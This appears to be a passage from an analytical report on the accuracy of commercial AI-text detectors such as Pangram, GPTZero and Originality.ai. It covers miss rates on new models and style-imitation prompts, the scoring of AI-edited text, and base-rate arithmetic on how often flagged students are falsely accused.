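GPT-5 was one of the two models that the academic detectors failed on, yet it was the easiest for Pangram to detect. This is probably because GPT-5 came out in August 2025, nine months before Pangram 3.3.2, so the company had plenty of time to train on its output. Muse-Glimmer came out almost three months after Pangram 3.3.2, which therefore can't have been trained on its output. But across the 23 versions, there was no significant relationship between release date and miss rate.

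Pangram's miss rate also varied by field of research. It missed 45.2 percent of the rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5 percent in the social sciences. Weighting all four fields by their number of papers gives an overall miss rate of about 32 percent.

That is far above the 0.00 percent miss rate that Masrour and colleagues report for academic writing in the model card for version 3.3. Both results can be correct, because the two tests used different texts, prompts and models. The card gives miss rates by type of writing but not by AI model, so a reader can't use it to predict the result for GPT-5, let alone for Muse-Glimmer.

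### Is Pangram 4 better on scientific text?

Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, shortly after Nakajima and Mizuno finished their queries. They didn't test its successor, Pangram 4, so their results can't be used to estimate its miss rates. A different experiment compares the two versions on scientific writing.

In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed passages one at a time from scientific papers written between 2019 and 2021. They gave an LLM the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing passage in the same style. The table shows how much of the text from five leading models each version of Pangram detected when the text was in LaTeX, the code scientists use to write formulas.

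| | Prose | Mathematical proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2, its own labels | 58.1% | 13.4% |
| Pangram 4, its own labels | 79.7% | 36.3% |
| Pangram 3.3.2, threshold reset to 0.1% false positives | 74.2% | 36.8% |
| Pangram 4, threshold reset to 0.1% false positives | 90.8% | 87.5% |

Pangram warns that text dominated by mathematics is outside the detector's main scope, so the results on prose are the fairer comparison. Pangram 4 missed about 20 percent of the prose, down from 42 percent for the older version but still about 60 times the 0.34 percent that the company reports for English text in general. When Huang and colleagues used text extracted from PDFs, which is what most readers have, Pangram 4 missed 30.6 percent of the prose.

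In the last two rows, Pangram 4 often scored AI passages higher than human ones, but not high enough to label them as AI. With a lower threshold, it would catch many more of them. Its results in these two rows look slightly better than they should, because the researchers set its threshold using the same 3,000 human passages they used to measure its false positives.

The current version misses much less on a broader range of texts. The result of about 97 percent for Pangram 4.1, given above, comes from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which drew its documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram. The result probably differs from the one on scientific prose because of both the type of text and the prompt. A model that has just read a whole paper by one author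 has a lot of style to copy.

### The same models with a different prompt

Epoch AI tested the effect of the prompt. Its 495 human passages come from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For each writer, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages of about 500 words. For the first, the model read five of the writer's passages and wrote a new one in the same style, on a subject it chose. For the second, it got only a short request on the same subject, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This gave 297 AI passages for each type of prompt.

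Epoch AI tested the versions of three commercial detectors that were available in June 2026. The table gives the share of texts each one got wrong.

| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| AI passages missed, plain prompt | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| AI passages missed, style imitation | 10.1% | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| – fiction only | 1% | 2% | 5% |
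| – blogs only | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| – scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detector Pangram made no mistakes on 792 human and AI texts when the AI texts were generated with plain prompts. A company could truthfully advertise that as 100 percent accuracy. But Pangram missed a quarter of the AI-written scientific passages when the models had examples to imitate.

Miss rates also varied by model. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, but only five of GPT-5.5's and four of Claude's. Originality.ai missed GPT-5.5's most often, 13 of 33. With so few passages in each group, the exact percentages are very uncertain, but no single model appears to be hardest for every detector.

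People may use a prompt like this without trying to fool a detector. A blogger might give a chatbot some old posts so that a new one sounds similar, and a scientist might do the same with earlier papers. A test that uses only plain prompts provides little evidence about how well a detector works on such text.

The extra misses may occur partly because detectors mainly learn the default style of chatbots. Companies first train a "base" model to continue any kind of text, then train it to follow instructions, which gives it much of its recognisable style. Kharisma describes a study in which detectors mistook text from base models for human writing but recognised text from the instruction-trained versions of the same models. Further training on one author's writing can also make a model's text harder to detect. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) cites an experiment in which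 Pangram caught only 3 percent of the output from LLMs trained to match particular authors.

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false flags were on fiction, where it flagged almost 10 percent of the human passages. In the University of Chicago study, it flagged only 0.25 percent of excerpts from novels. The studies used different texts and thresholds, and probably different versions of the detector, so neither result could reliably predict the other.

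### How "mixed" verdicts change the result

Epoch AI counted every "Mixed" label from Pangram or GPTZero as an error, because no passage in its test was part human and part AI. Someone who checks essays might not count a "Mixed" label on a fully AI-written essay as an error, because it would at least make them look more closely.

Of the 30 AI-written style imitations that Pangram didn't label "AI", it labelled 12 "Mixed". GPTZero did the same for 6 of 32. If "Mixed" counts as a catch, Pangram's miss rate on style imitations falls from 10.1 to 6.1 percent, and GPTZero's from 10.8 to 8.8 percent. Originality.ai doesn't use the label, so its rate stays at 17.8 percent.

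Counting "Mixed" as a catch usually increases false accusations, because human texts with that label then count as accused. It added none in this test, because neither detector gave the label to any of the 495 human passages. A maker that counts "Mixed" as a catch on AI texts but ignores it on human texts would be choosing whichever rule makes its detector look better.

### What detector makers do when a new model appears

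When a new model comes out, detector developers usually generate text with it, check how much of that text their current detector catches, and add the text to the training data for the next version. In 2024, this retraining made little difference to Pangram's detector. According to Pangram, the detector was already 99.78 percent accurate on GPT-4o, 99.12 percent on Claude 3 and 99.58 percent on Llama 3 before retraining. Retraining raised all three figures to at least 99.76 percent.

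GPT-5.4 was harder to detect, but results from two tests of Pangram differed widely on how much harder. OpenAI released the model on 5 March 2026, and a day later Masrour (2026), in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?*, reported that Pangram had caught 1,135 of 1,141 samples (99.5 percent) without having trained on the model. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite scientific abstracts, Pangram labelled only 34 percent of them as AI-written or AI-assisted.

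Ren and colleagues can't fully explain the difference, but suggest that their texts may have been shorter and their prompts unlike those in Pangram's training data. The company made its samples with its own system for generating AI text. If that system also produces the training data, the company tested its detector on text from a new model but with familiar prompts. The prompts alone can't explain the 34 percent, because Pangram was nearly perfect on abstracts by older models. A new model and an unfamiliar task may together have caused the failure.

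In Ren and colleagues' test, Pangram became much better at detecting GPT-5.4 after version 3.3.2 came out in May. When Pangram announced version 3.3, it reported a threefold improvement on GPT-5.5 Pro and a more than fourfold improvement on Claude Opus 4.7, but did not give the miss rates before or after. Anyone who checked texts with Pangram in March or April was using a detector with a weakness that the company did not describe to users until mid-May.

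The dates below show how quickly both sides changed in 2026. They come from Pangram's announcements and from Nakajima and Mizuno's list of models.

| Date in 2026 | Detector | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Pangram 3.1 | |
| 27 February | Pangram 3.2 | |
| 5 March | | GPT-5.4 |
| 23 April | | GPT-5.5 |
| 13–18 May | Pangram 3.3, 3.3.1 and 3.3.2 | |
| 23 June | | Three versions of GPT-5.6 |
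| 29 July | Pangram 4 | |
| 5 August | | Qwen3.8 |
| 9 August | | Muse-Glimmer |
| 30 September | End of Pangram 3 | |

Even a small update to a detector can matter. Pangram called version 3.3.2 a bug fix but said it might change the result for up to 3 percent of texts. That is 150 times the 0.02 percent error rate implied by 99.98 percent accuracy.

An update can also make a detector worse on some texts. Kharisma points out that Pangram 4 scored lower than Pangram 3 on every part of the DetectRL benchmark, which dates from 2024. This could be a mild case of what happened to Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors when trained only on recent models, although Pangram hasn't given a cause.

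Users may not know that their detector has changed. Until the end of September, software that sent texts to Pangram without naming a version got results from Pangram 3. After that, Kharisma explains, it got results from Pangram 4. Copyleaks has also warned that scans from before and after its move from version 8.1 to version 9 may give different results, according to *AI Detection*, a help page for staff at the University of Illinois Springfield.

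### What a usable claim includes

An accuracy claim therefore needs to name the detector version, the AI models and the date of the test. With the version, readers can check whether the figure applies to their detector. The list of models shows what the figure covers, and the date helps rule out later models. The Epoch AI results show that a description of the prompts is just as important, but detector makers publish it less often.

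Pangram 4's model card meets most of these requirements. It gives a separate miss rate for each of 26 AI models, from 0.130 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.605 percent for Grok 4.3. These rates differ far less than those in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, where the lowest miss rate was 6.5 percent. The card's list can't include Muse-Glimmer, which came out 11 days after Pangram 4.

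## What does accuracy mean when a person and an AI both shaped the text?

Most of the error rates so far come from tests in which either a person or an AI wrote the whole text. In practice, both often shape the same text. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two thirds of the messages about writing asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise change the user's own text. A detector's accuracy on purely human and purely AI texts is weak evidence of how it will classify mixed ones.

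### Three kinds of shared writing

Suppose a person writes the first 60 percent of a restaurant review and ChatGPT writes the rest. Every word in this mixed text has one author, so a tester can check whether the detector finds the point where the author changes. A single verdict on the whole review is harder to score because labelling rules differ. Even if Pangram 4 finds the boundary exactly, it labels the review "Mixed", while the rule in *IdeaLens* labels it "human". Detectors also differ in how finely they can divide a text. Pangram 3.1 gave one label to each window of text, so a single human sentence inside an AI passage couldn't get its own label.

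Now suppose the person writes the whole review and asks ChatGPT to add detail, which makes it AI-edited text. ChatGPT rewords every sentence but keeps the person's meaning. Thai and colleagues argue that no word or sentence in such a text has a single author. A tester can still measure how much the AI changed, but has to decide how much change turns a human text into an AI one.

A person can also take the ideas from an AI and write every sentence themselves. A detector that judges prose should label that text "human". A teacher who set the essay to see the student's own argument may care more about where the ideas came from, and checking that requires a different test.

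### How EditLens measures editing

EditLens is the method behind every version of Pangram 3, and three of its four authors are from Pangram. Its dataset starts with reviews, stories, news and educational web articles that people wrote before 2022. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edited these texts using 303 prompts, such as "Make this more descriptive" and "Can you help my essay get a better grade?", and also wrote a fully AI version of each text. The training set had 60,000 examples, and the whole dataset cost about $530 to make.

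Thai and colleagues then gave each edited text a number for its distance from the original. One way to do this uses an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a long list of numbers. If *u* is the list for the original and *v* the list for the edited text, the cosine distance is:

change = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The change is 0 when the edited text is identical to the original, and it increases as the two texts differ more. Human texts counted as 0 and fully AI texts as 1.

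The other measure compares short phrases. If 150 of the 200 phrases in the edited text closely match a phrase in the original, the similarity is 0.75 and the change is 0.25. Deletions don't count, so if an AI cuts an essay to half its length without rewording the rest, the measured change is zero, although choosing what to cut can be a large part of editing.

Finally, the researchers trained a network to predict the amount of change using only the edited text, because a teacher usually has the essay but not the draft. The network can use patterns that AI editors leave in the text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often.

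But the same polished essay could come from a poor draft that an AI changed a lot or a good draft that it barely touched. The network can at best predict the average change behind texts that look like this one. If half of those texts had changed by 0.2 and half by 0.6, the prediction would be 0.4, which is wrong for all of them.

A single number also doesn't show where the changes are. *MixDetect* (2026) measures the scope and intensity of the editing separately, then multiplies them to get the overall amount. Heavy rewriting (intensity 0.8) of a fifth of an essay gives 0.16, and so does light editing (0.2) of four fifths of it. A teacher might allow the light editing but object to an AI-written conclusion.

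### Where does light editing end?

To check their measures, Thai and colleagues showed three annotators 100 human texts, each with two AI-edited versions, and asked which version contained more AI edits. The annotators and the cosine measure agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 when ties were excluded (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This supports the measure's ranking of texts, but it doesn't show where light editing becomes heavy, because the annotators only compared versions.

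To separate human texts from those with any AI involvement, the researchers set the threshold for one version of EditLens at 0.039 and got 93.8 percent accuracy. To separate fully AI texts from everything else, they set it at 0.960 and got 96.4 percent. A text with a score of 0.5 counts as AI in the first test but not in the second.

Pangram had to make similar choices for its labels. In an example from Pangram's technical post on version 3.0, ChatGPT edited a person's paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro in three ways.

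| Request to ChatGPT | Score | Pangram 3.0's label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean it up for a literary journal | 0.52 | Lightly edited |
| Make the language more vibrant | 0.79 | Moderately edited |
| Rewrite it in Ishiguro's style | 0.89 | Fully AI |

All three versions started from a person's draft, including the one labelled fully AI. Pangram says that drawing these lines is "more of an art than a science", and its labels have changed. In November 2025 the company used five, including "heavily edited", to analyse peer reviews for the AI conference ICLR, but the product it released in December had four. Version 3.3 also changed the scoring scale, and a score of 0.52 on the new scale means moderate assistance.

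Some of the ICLR reviewers then described how they had used AI. One had used an LLM to smooth the English, and Pangram rated all of that person's reviews as fully human. Another had written in Chinese and had GPT translate the reviews. Pangram rated one as lightly edited, two as moderately edited and two as heavily edited, although the definitions it published a month later list translation as light assistance. These are only two people's reports, but they suggest that someone who used AI only for language help can't predict which label their text will get.

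### What happened to 642 abstracts

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested how commercial detectors treat AI-edited research abstracts. They collected 642 published English abstracts, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each: an improvement based on the abstract alone, an improvement based on the abstract and the article, and a new abstract based on the article alone.

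The researchers ran all the texts through Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero and counted a score of 0.5 or more as a flag. The table shows what share of each kind of text the detectors flagged.

| | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewrite of the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Rewrite using the article too | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
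| New abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 early originals, which puts the upper limit on the false positive rate at about 1 percent. These abstracts weren't easy for every tool, since GPT-5 Nano, a general LLM that the researchers also tried as a detector, flagged 46.7 percent of them.

Results on the recent abstracts varied widely by discipline.

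| Discipline, 2023–25 | Abstracts | Originals flagged by Pangram | Originals flagged by GPTZero | Rewrites of the abstract flagged by Pangram | Rewrites of the abstract flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 95 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 73.7% | 46.3% |
| Computer science | 83 | 9.6% | 6.0% | 69.9% | 36.1% |
| Political science | 79 | 24.1% | 15.2% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| Theology | 79 | 26.6% | 15.2% | 92.4% | 58.2% |

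By 2023 the writers could have used ChatGPT, and nobody knows which of them did, so the flags on recent originals aren't proven errors. Most of them are probably correct. If the usual style of political science and theology triggered Pangram, it should also have flagged some of the 152 early abstracts from those fields, and it flagged none. Even if its false-flag rate for those fields were at the upper limit of about 2 percent, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about three of the 158 recent abstracts, far fewer than the 40 it flagged.

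Something must have changed in those fields after 2015, most likely that authors began to use AI. Human authors may instead have picked up some of AI's style, or Pangram may have trained on some of the early abstracts.

Karr and colleagues say that these figures are flag rates, not false positive rates. But in an appendix they call the figures inconsistent with the makers' advertised false positive rates of under 1 percent. That comparison works only if people wrote a fair number of the flagged abstracts without AI, which the study can't establish.

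The researchers also suggest that detectors react to academic vocabulary, since texts with more long words and more words from a standard academic list tended to get higher scores. The correlations were modest, at 0.30 to 0.35, and cover both the originals and Gemini's rewrites. They could be partly due to Gemini using such words more often, so they don't show that human authors who write in an academic style risk higher scores.

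### Was it light editing?

The study claims that detectors penalize honest, permitted editing. It uses the first kind of rewrite to represent such editing, but those rewrites involved more than corrections. The prompt instructed Gemini to act as an expert scientist, rewrite the abstract to "sound better and more human-like", and make at least some changes. Pangram's definitions classify readability changes as light assistance and a new style or tone as moderate assistance, so these rewrites could belong to either group.

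Karr and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their prompt is closer to "light generative rewriting" than to fixing grammar. They don't report how much of each abstract Gemini changed. A student who asked an AI only to correct grammar can't use the 64 or 80 percent to estimate the risk of being flagged.

The threshold also makes the result hard to interpret. Pangram 3.0 labelled a score of 0.52 "lightly edited", so some of the texts that Karr and colleagues counted as flagged may have had that label. There can't have been many among the recent rewrites, because at least three quarters scored above 0.93. Scores for the early rewrites varied much more, and a quarter were about 0.14 or lower. The study reports only scores, so it can't show how well Pangram's labels separate editing from full generation.

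Both detectors distinguished the early abstracts from Gemini's rewrites of them well, with an AUROC of 0.98 for Pangram and 0.92 for GPTZero. Whether a flag on a rewrite is correct depends on what counts as AI-written. The table gives each detector's accuracy on the 306 early originals and the 306 rewrites made from the abstract alone, calculated from the published rates.

| If the rewrites count as | Pangram's accuracy | GPTZero's accuracy |
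|---|---|---|
| AI text | 82.2% | 68.8% |
| Human text | 67.8% | 81.2% |

Given the same texts and scores, Pangram is the better detector if the university bans AI rewriting, and GPTZero is better if the university allows it.

Other researchers have chosen one definition or the other. Nakajima and Mizuno counted every AI-rewritten abstract as AI text. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, had ten LLMs polish 400 Arabic articles and counted the results as human. Originality.ai flagged 8 percent of the untouched articles, but 88 percent of those in which Mistral or Gemma 3 had been told to polish just 10 percent of the text. That 88 percent is a terrible false positive rate for a publisher that allows polishing, but a good detection rate for one that bans all AI use.

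Pangram's own test produced much lower rates. Kharisma reports that the company had Grammarly, Apple Intelligence and Gemini edit student writing, and that Pangram 3 labelled 0.18 percent of the edited texts as fully AI-generated, while Pangram 4 labelled 0.01 percent. Even the lower of Karr and colleagues' two rates for Pangram, 64.4 percent, is more than 350 times the Pangram 3 figure. However, the two tests used different editing and different types of writing, and Pangram counted only texts that received its most serious label. Turnitin may overstate minor AI use and understate heavy use, according to a study described in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026).

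Detectors' miss rates on text from tools built to disguise AI writing vary widely between tests. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero each missed about 96 percent or more of this text. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram performed well on it, and in Pangram's own test, Pangram 4 missed about 1 percent.

### Who wrote the prose, and who had the ideas?

In August 2026 Pangram rated a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100 percent AI-generated. As *IdeaLens* recounts, Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, the newspaper's opinion editor, defended the piece, saying it expressed Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Pangram and Gigot could both be right, because Pangram's rating concerns the wording and Gigot was talking about the argument.

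The *IdeaLens* researchers built a detector for ideas. It reduces a document to an outline of paraphrased points, which removes most of the original wording, and classifies the outline. They tested it on AI prose written from human plans. As the plans became more detailed, the share of texts that IdeaLens flagged fell from 95 to 7 percent, while Pangram 4 still flagged 92 percent. Both detectors worked as intended, since the ideas increasingly came from people but an AI wrote all the sentences.

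IdeaLens also flagged the ideas in Druckenmiller's op-ed as AI-generated. Its creators warn that the flag is a prediction, not direct evidence of how he wrote the piece. Gigot offered no drafts or chat logs to support his account.

The November 2026 study *Frontier models need only one text* scored prose and ideas separately. The table shows how often three detectors correctly judged who wrote the prose in a sample of 860 documents. Claude Fable 5.2 is a general LLM that received only a prompt, and ProseLens is a prose detector from the *IdeaLens* researchers.

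| Prose by | Ideas from | Pangram 4.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ProseLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A person | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| A person | An AI | 96.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| An AI | An AI | 96.5% | 96.5% | 93.4% |
| An AI | A person | Not scored | 81.2% | 48.2% |

Pangram 4.1's average over the first three rows is 97.5 percent. The researchers left Pangram out of the last row because its definition of AI-edited text differs from theirs. They counted any human text that had passed through an LLM as AI prose, however small the edit. In one of their source datasets, the lightest edits changed a median of only 2 percent of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a certain amount, so under its definition "human" can be the correct label for a lightly edited text.

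Leaving out the row was reasonable, but it matters a lot for the average. If Pangram 4.1 had scored 48.2 percent there, as ProseLens did, its average over all four rows would have been 85.2 percent instead of 97.5 percent. The higher figure does not cover human writing that an AI has polished, and polishing is one of the most common uses of chatbots.

The 4 percent in the second row are also false positives, because people wrote the prose. The row appears to rest on 50 stories, which would mean Pangram 4.1 flagged two of them. In *IdeaLens*, Pangram 4 flagged four of 50 such stories (8 percent), which is compatible with a true rate from 2 to 19 percent. By contrast, Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 English documents in the November study for which people had supplied both the ideas and the prose.

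Chance can't plausibly explain that difference. The writers may have carried over phrases or a structure from the AI's plan, and Pangram may have detected them. If so, a student who asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes every sentence alone is more likely to be falsely flagged than the usual human baselines indicate.

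## How likely is it that a flagged text was written by AI?

A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 doesn't tell a teacher or editor how likely it is that a person wrote a flagged text, although many people think it does. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, which carefully tested Pangram on 45 old books, takes the company's advertised rate to mean that a passage Pangram calls AI has "only a one in ten thousand chance" of being human-written.

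The advertised rate is the chance that Pangram flags a text if a person wrote it, but the teacher needs the chance that a person wrote a text if Pangram flagged it. In a *Philosophy of Science* paper, Dethier calls confusing the two the base-rate fallacy. These probabilities can differ greatly. People wrote all 45 of the old books, so even if Pangram had flagged only one in 10,000 of the printed passages, the chance that a person wrote that passage would have been 100 percent.

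The percentage a detector displays also isn't the probability that AI wrote the text. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* points out that many people read "100% AI" as complete certainty, but Pangram means that it attributes all of the text to AI.

### Precision depends on how common AI text is

The number the teacher needs is the detector's precision, the share of flagged texts that really are AI-generated. The correct flags, as a share of all texts, are the prevalence times the detection rate. The false flags are the human share times the false positive rate. Precision is therefore:

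precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The table applies this to a million texts and a detector that catches 99 percent of AI text.

| Prevalence | False positive rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 9,900 | 99 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 990 | 799 | 55% |

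In the first row, the detector correctly classifies 99 percent of human texts and 99 percent of AI texts, yet half its flags are wrong. Human texts are 99 times as common, so the 1 percent that are wrongly flagged equal in number the 99 percent of AI texts that are correctly flagged. In the third row, the false positive rate is lower than most companies advertise, but 45 percent of the flags are still wrong because AI texts are so rare.

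The same calculation is easier with odds. The odds that a flagged text is AI-generated equal the odds before the check multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate. In the first row, the odds before the check are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 99, so the odds after a flag are even.

Missed AI texts lower precision much less than false flags do. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram 3.3.2 caught only about 20 percent of the abstracts that Muse-Glimmer had rewritten, with a false positive rate of 0.02 percent. If 1 percent of a journal's abstracts were rewrites of that kind, 91 percent of the flags would be correct. But a "human" verdict would be weak evidence of human authorship, because the detector would miss about four in five of the rewrites.

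A prevalence of 1 percent is also low for some classrooms. In the university course described in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, in the terms after ChatGPT's release, Pangram labelled between 6 and 42 percent of the sampled responses as AI or mixed. The share fell from 42 to 6 percent in the term when the teacher announced the checks and gave zeros for AI-written work. If those shares were close to the true prevalence, the precision of a detector with a 99 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false positive rate would have fallen from 98.6 to 86.3 percent. Flags become less reliable when students are deterred from using AI, because fewer of the texts checked are AI-written. With a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, however, precision would have stayed above 99.8 percent.

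The right prevalence is the share of AI-written texts among texts like the flagged one, which depends on what else the teacher knows. A flag on an essay that a student wrote by hand in an exam room is almost certainly wrong. The same flag is much more likely to be right in a course where many students have admitted to using AI.

### Narayanan's calculation

A detector can have very high precision and still wrongly flag many people if it checks each of them often enough. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, made this argument in December 2025 using Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. He estimated that a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work during a four-year degree, based on at least 30 courses with about five assessments each, many of which contain several problems. If instructors checked everything, he concluded, 5 to 10 percent of students would be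 falsely accused at some point. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) brought his argument to a wider audience.

If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* human-written pieces is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*

This gives 4.9 percent for 500 pieces and 9.5 percent for 1,000, so the arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the two inputs.

Penn (2026), in *AI Detectors and the Hidden Cost of False Accusations*, assumes a student submits 45 to 60 graded pieces a year, or 180 to 240 over four years. With a false positive rate of 0.02 percent, he estimates the student's risk of a false flag at about 1.2 percent a year. The next table shows how the risk over a degree changes under different assumptions.

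| Pieces checked | False positive rate | Students with at least one false flag |
|---|---|---|
| 500–1,000 | 0.01%, Pangram's general claim | 4.9–9.5% |
| 500–1,000 | 0.004%, Pangram's 2025 figure for academic essays | 2.0–3.9% |
| 180–240 | 0.01% | 1.8–2.4% |
| 180–240 | 0.02%, Penn's assumption | 3.5–4.7% |
| 180–240 | 0.16%, any AI label from Pangram 3.0 | 25–32% |
| 180–240 | 0.5%, roughly Turnitin's figure | 59–70% |

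Narayanan's count of 1,000 pieces is probably higher than the number instructors would check. Thirty courses with five assessments each make only 150 pieces, so the rest must come mostly from separate problems within assessments. Many of those would be calculations or short answers, and Pangram advises against checking mathematics, very short responses and formulaic text. With 150 pieces and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, an honest student's risk of at least one false flag would be 1.5 percent. But the last two rows show that his argument holds with fewer than 1,000 pieces. Even with 150, most honest students would get a false flag before they graduated if the detector wrongly flagged 1 in 200 human texts.

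These percentages also assume that false flags fall on students at random. Liam Dugan, who led the RAID benchmark, doubts this. Requarth reports in *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix* that Dugan thinks most people may never get a false flag, while others get far more than their share because "they just happen to write like AI".

Suppose 1,000 students each submit 200 pieces, and an AI wrote 5 percent of them. A detector with a 99 percent detection rate and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would catch 9,900 AI pieces and wrongly flag 19 human ones. If errors were independent, about 19 students would get one false flag each. If all 19 false flags went to five students with an unusual style, each would get about four. Fewer students would be affected than Narayanan's formula predicts, but each would have a much harder time proving their innocence.

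In both cases, 99.8 percent of the flags would be correct. So Pangram's defenders would be right that a flag is almost always correct, and Narayanan would also be right that checking everything would put a noticeable number of honest students under suspicion.

Pangram's chief executive had addressed the risk to individual students before Narayanan made his calculation. In *What happens when an AI detector makes a mistake?* (Spero, 2025), he advises teachers to ask a flagged student about AI use and look at drafts or the revision history. If the student denies using AI but has no proof, he says the teacher can give them the benefit of the doubt and ask them to keep records in future.

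Narayanan had considered this approach and rejected it. He thinks the ways of gathering more evidence either don't work or require the teacher to start disciplinary proceedings first, and that even students who are later cleared suffer anxiety and lose time. He is right that a false positive rate doesn't measure these harms. But a teacher who already collects version histories from everyone, as the one in the university course did, can check them without accusing anyone. How much harm a false flag does therefore depends a lot on whether such records exist.

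### Why a second check may add little

Spero's advice becomes riskier when a student is flagged repeatedly. He recommends escalating such cases because "the odds of multiple mistakes are miniscule". At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that two given human-written essays are both flagged is 1 in 100 million, but only if the errors are independent. If the student's style caused the first error, it could easily cause the second. The five unlucky students in the example above would all look guilty under Spero's rule.

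Suppose a text has a 50 percent chance of being AI-generated after one detector flags it, as in the first precision example, and a second detector flags it too. The second detector catches 99 percent of AI texts, including 99 percent of those the first one flagged. The second flag raises that chance by an amount that depends on how often the second detector also flags human texts that the first one wrongly flagged.

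| Share of the first detector's false flags that the second repeats | Chance that a text flagged by both is AI-generated |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 100% | 50% |

In a 2023 test on 91 human-written TOEFL essays, seven detectors made many of the same errors. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) reports that their average false positive rate was 61.3 percent and that all seven flagged the same 18 essays, about a fifth of the total. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have agreed on about three essays at most. So even agreement among all seven detectors would not have proved that a student used AI.

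Detectors with different designs can make independent errors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tested two free detectors on 1.77 million English or partly English web pages from before 2022. One was an open version of Pangram, a trained classifier, and the other was Binoculars, which measures how predictable the text is. Both flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. This result may not apply to essays. The open Pangram model's false flags clustered on particular websites, probably because of page templates, which don't appear in student work. An essay in plain, predictable prose might mislead both detectors.

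The same researchers found that detectors from the same company tend to miss the same AI texts. On RAID, Pangram 4 missed 36 percent of the AI texts that the open Pangram model had missed, but only 4 percent of those it had caught. So two "human" verdicts from related detectors are weaker evidence of human authorship than they seem.

Running the same text through the same detector again usually adds no evidence about who wrote it. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* reports that Pangram twice rated a passage its author had written himself as 100 percent AI, but rated his whole essay 100 percent human. The second scan of the passage showed only that Pangram gave the same answer to the same input. Drafts or a conversation about the essay are more useful because they don't depend on the style of the finished text.

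### Measuring AI use across many texts

Narayanan called Pangram's analysis of ICLR peer reviews a good application of detectors because it estimated overall AI use without accusing individuals. A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can estimate what share of a large collection is AI-generated without knowing which flags are wrong.

The flags in a collection come from two sources:

flag rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

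Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the invented university example at the start of this report, with 1,000 essays, the flag rate was 18.8 percent, the false positive rate 1 percent and the detection rate 90 percent. The formula gives 17.8 / 89 = 20 percent, which is the true prevalence.

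Correcting for false positives can change a comparison as well as a total. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) estimated AI use in computer science papers from the adjectives in groups of abstracts. On papers from 2020 to 2022, the method wrongly attributed 13.1 percent of review papers to AI, compared with 1.9 percent of other papers. After correction, the 2025 estimates were 28.2 percent for review papers and 18.9 percent for others, a gap of about 9 points. The correction formula implies uncorrected figures of about 38 and 20 percent, so false positives accounted for nearly half the apparent gap.

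Elazar and Antoniak assumed that the method missed no AI text. If it missed some, their corrected estimates are too low. Pangram, which had no false positives on a sample of the older papers, flagged 43.3 percent of the review papers and 23.3 percent of the others in 2025.

### How much of the web is AI-generated?

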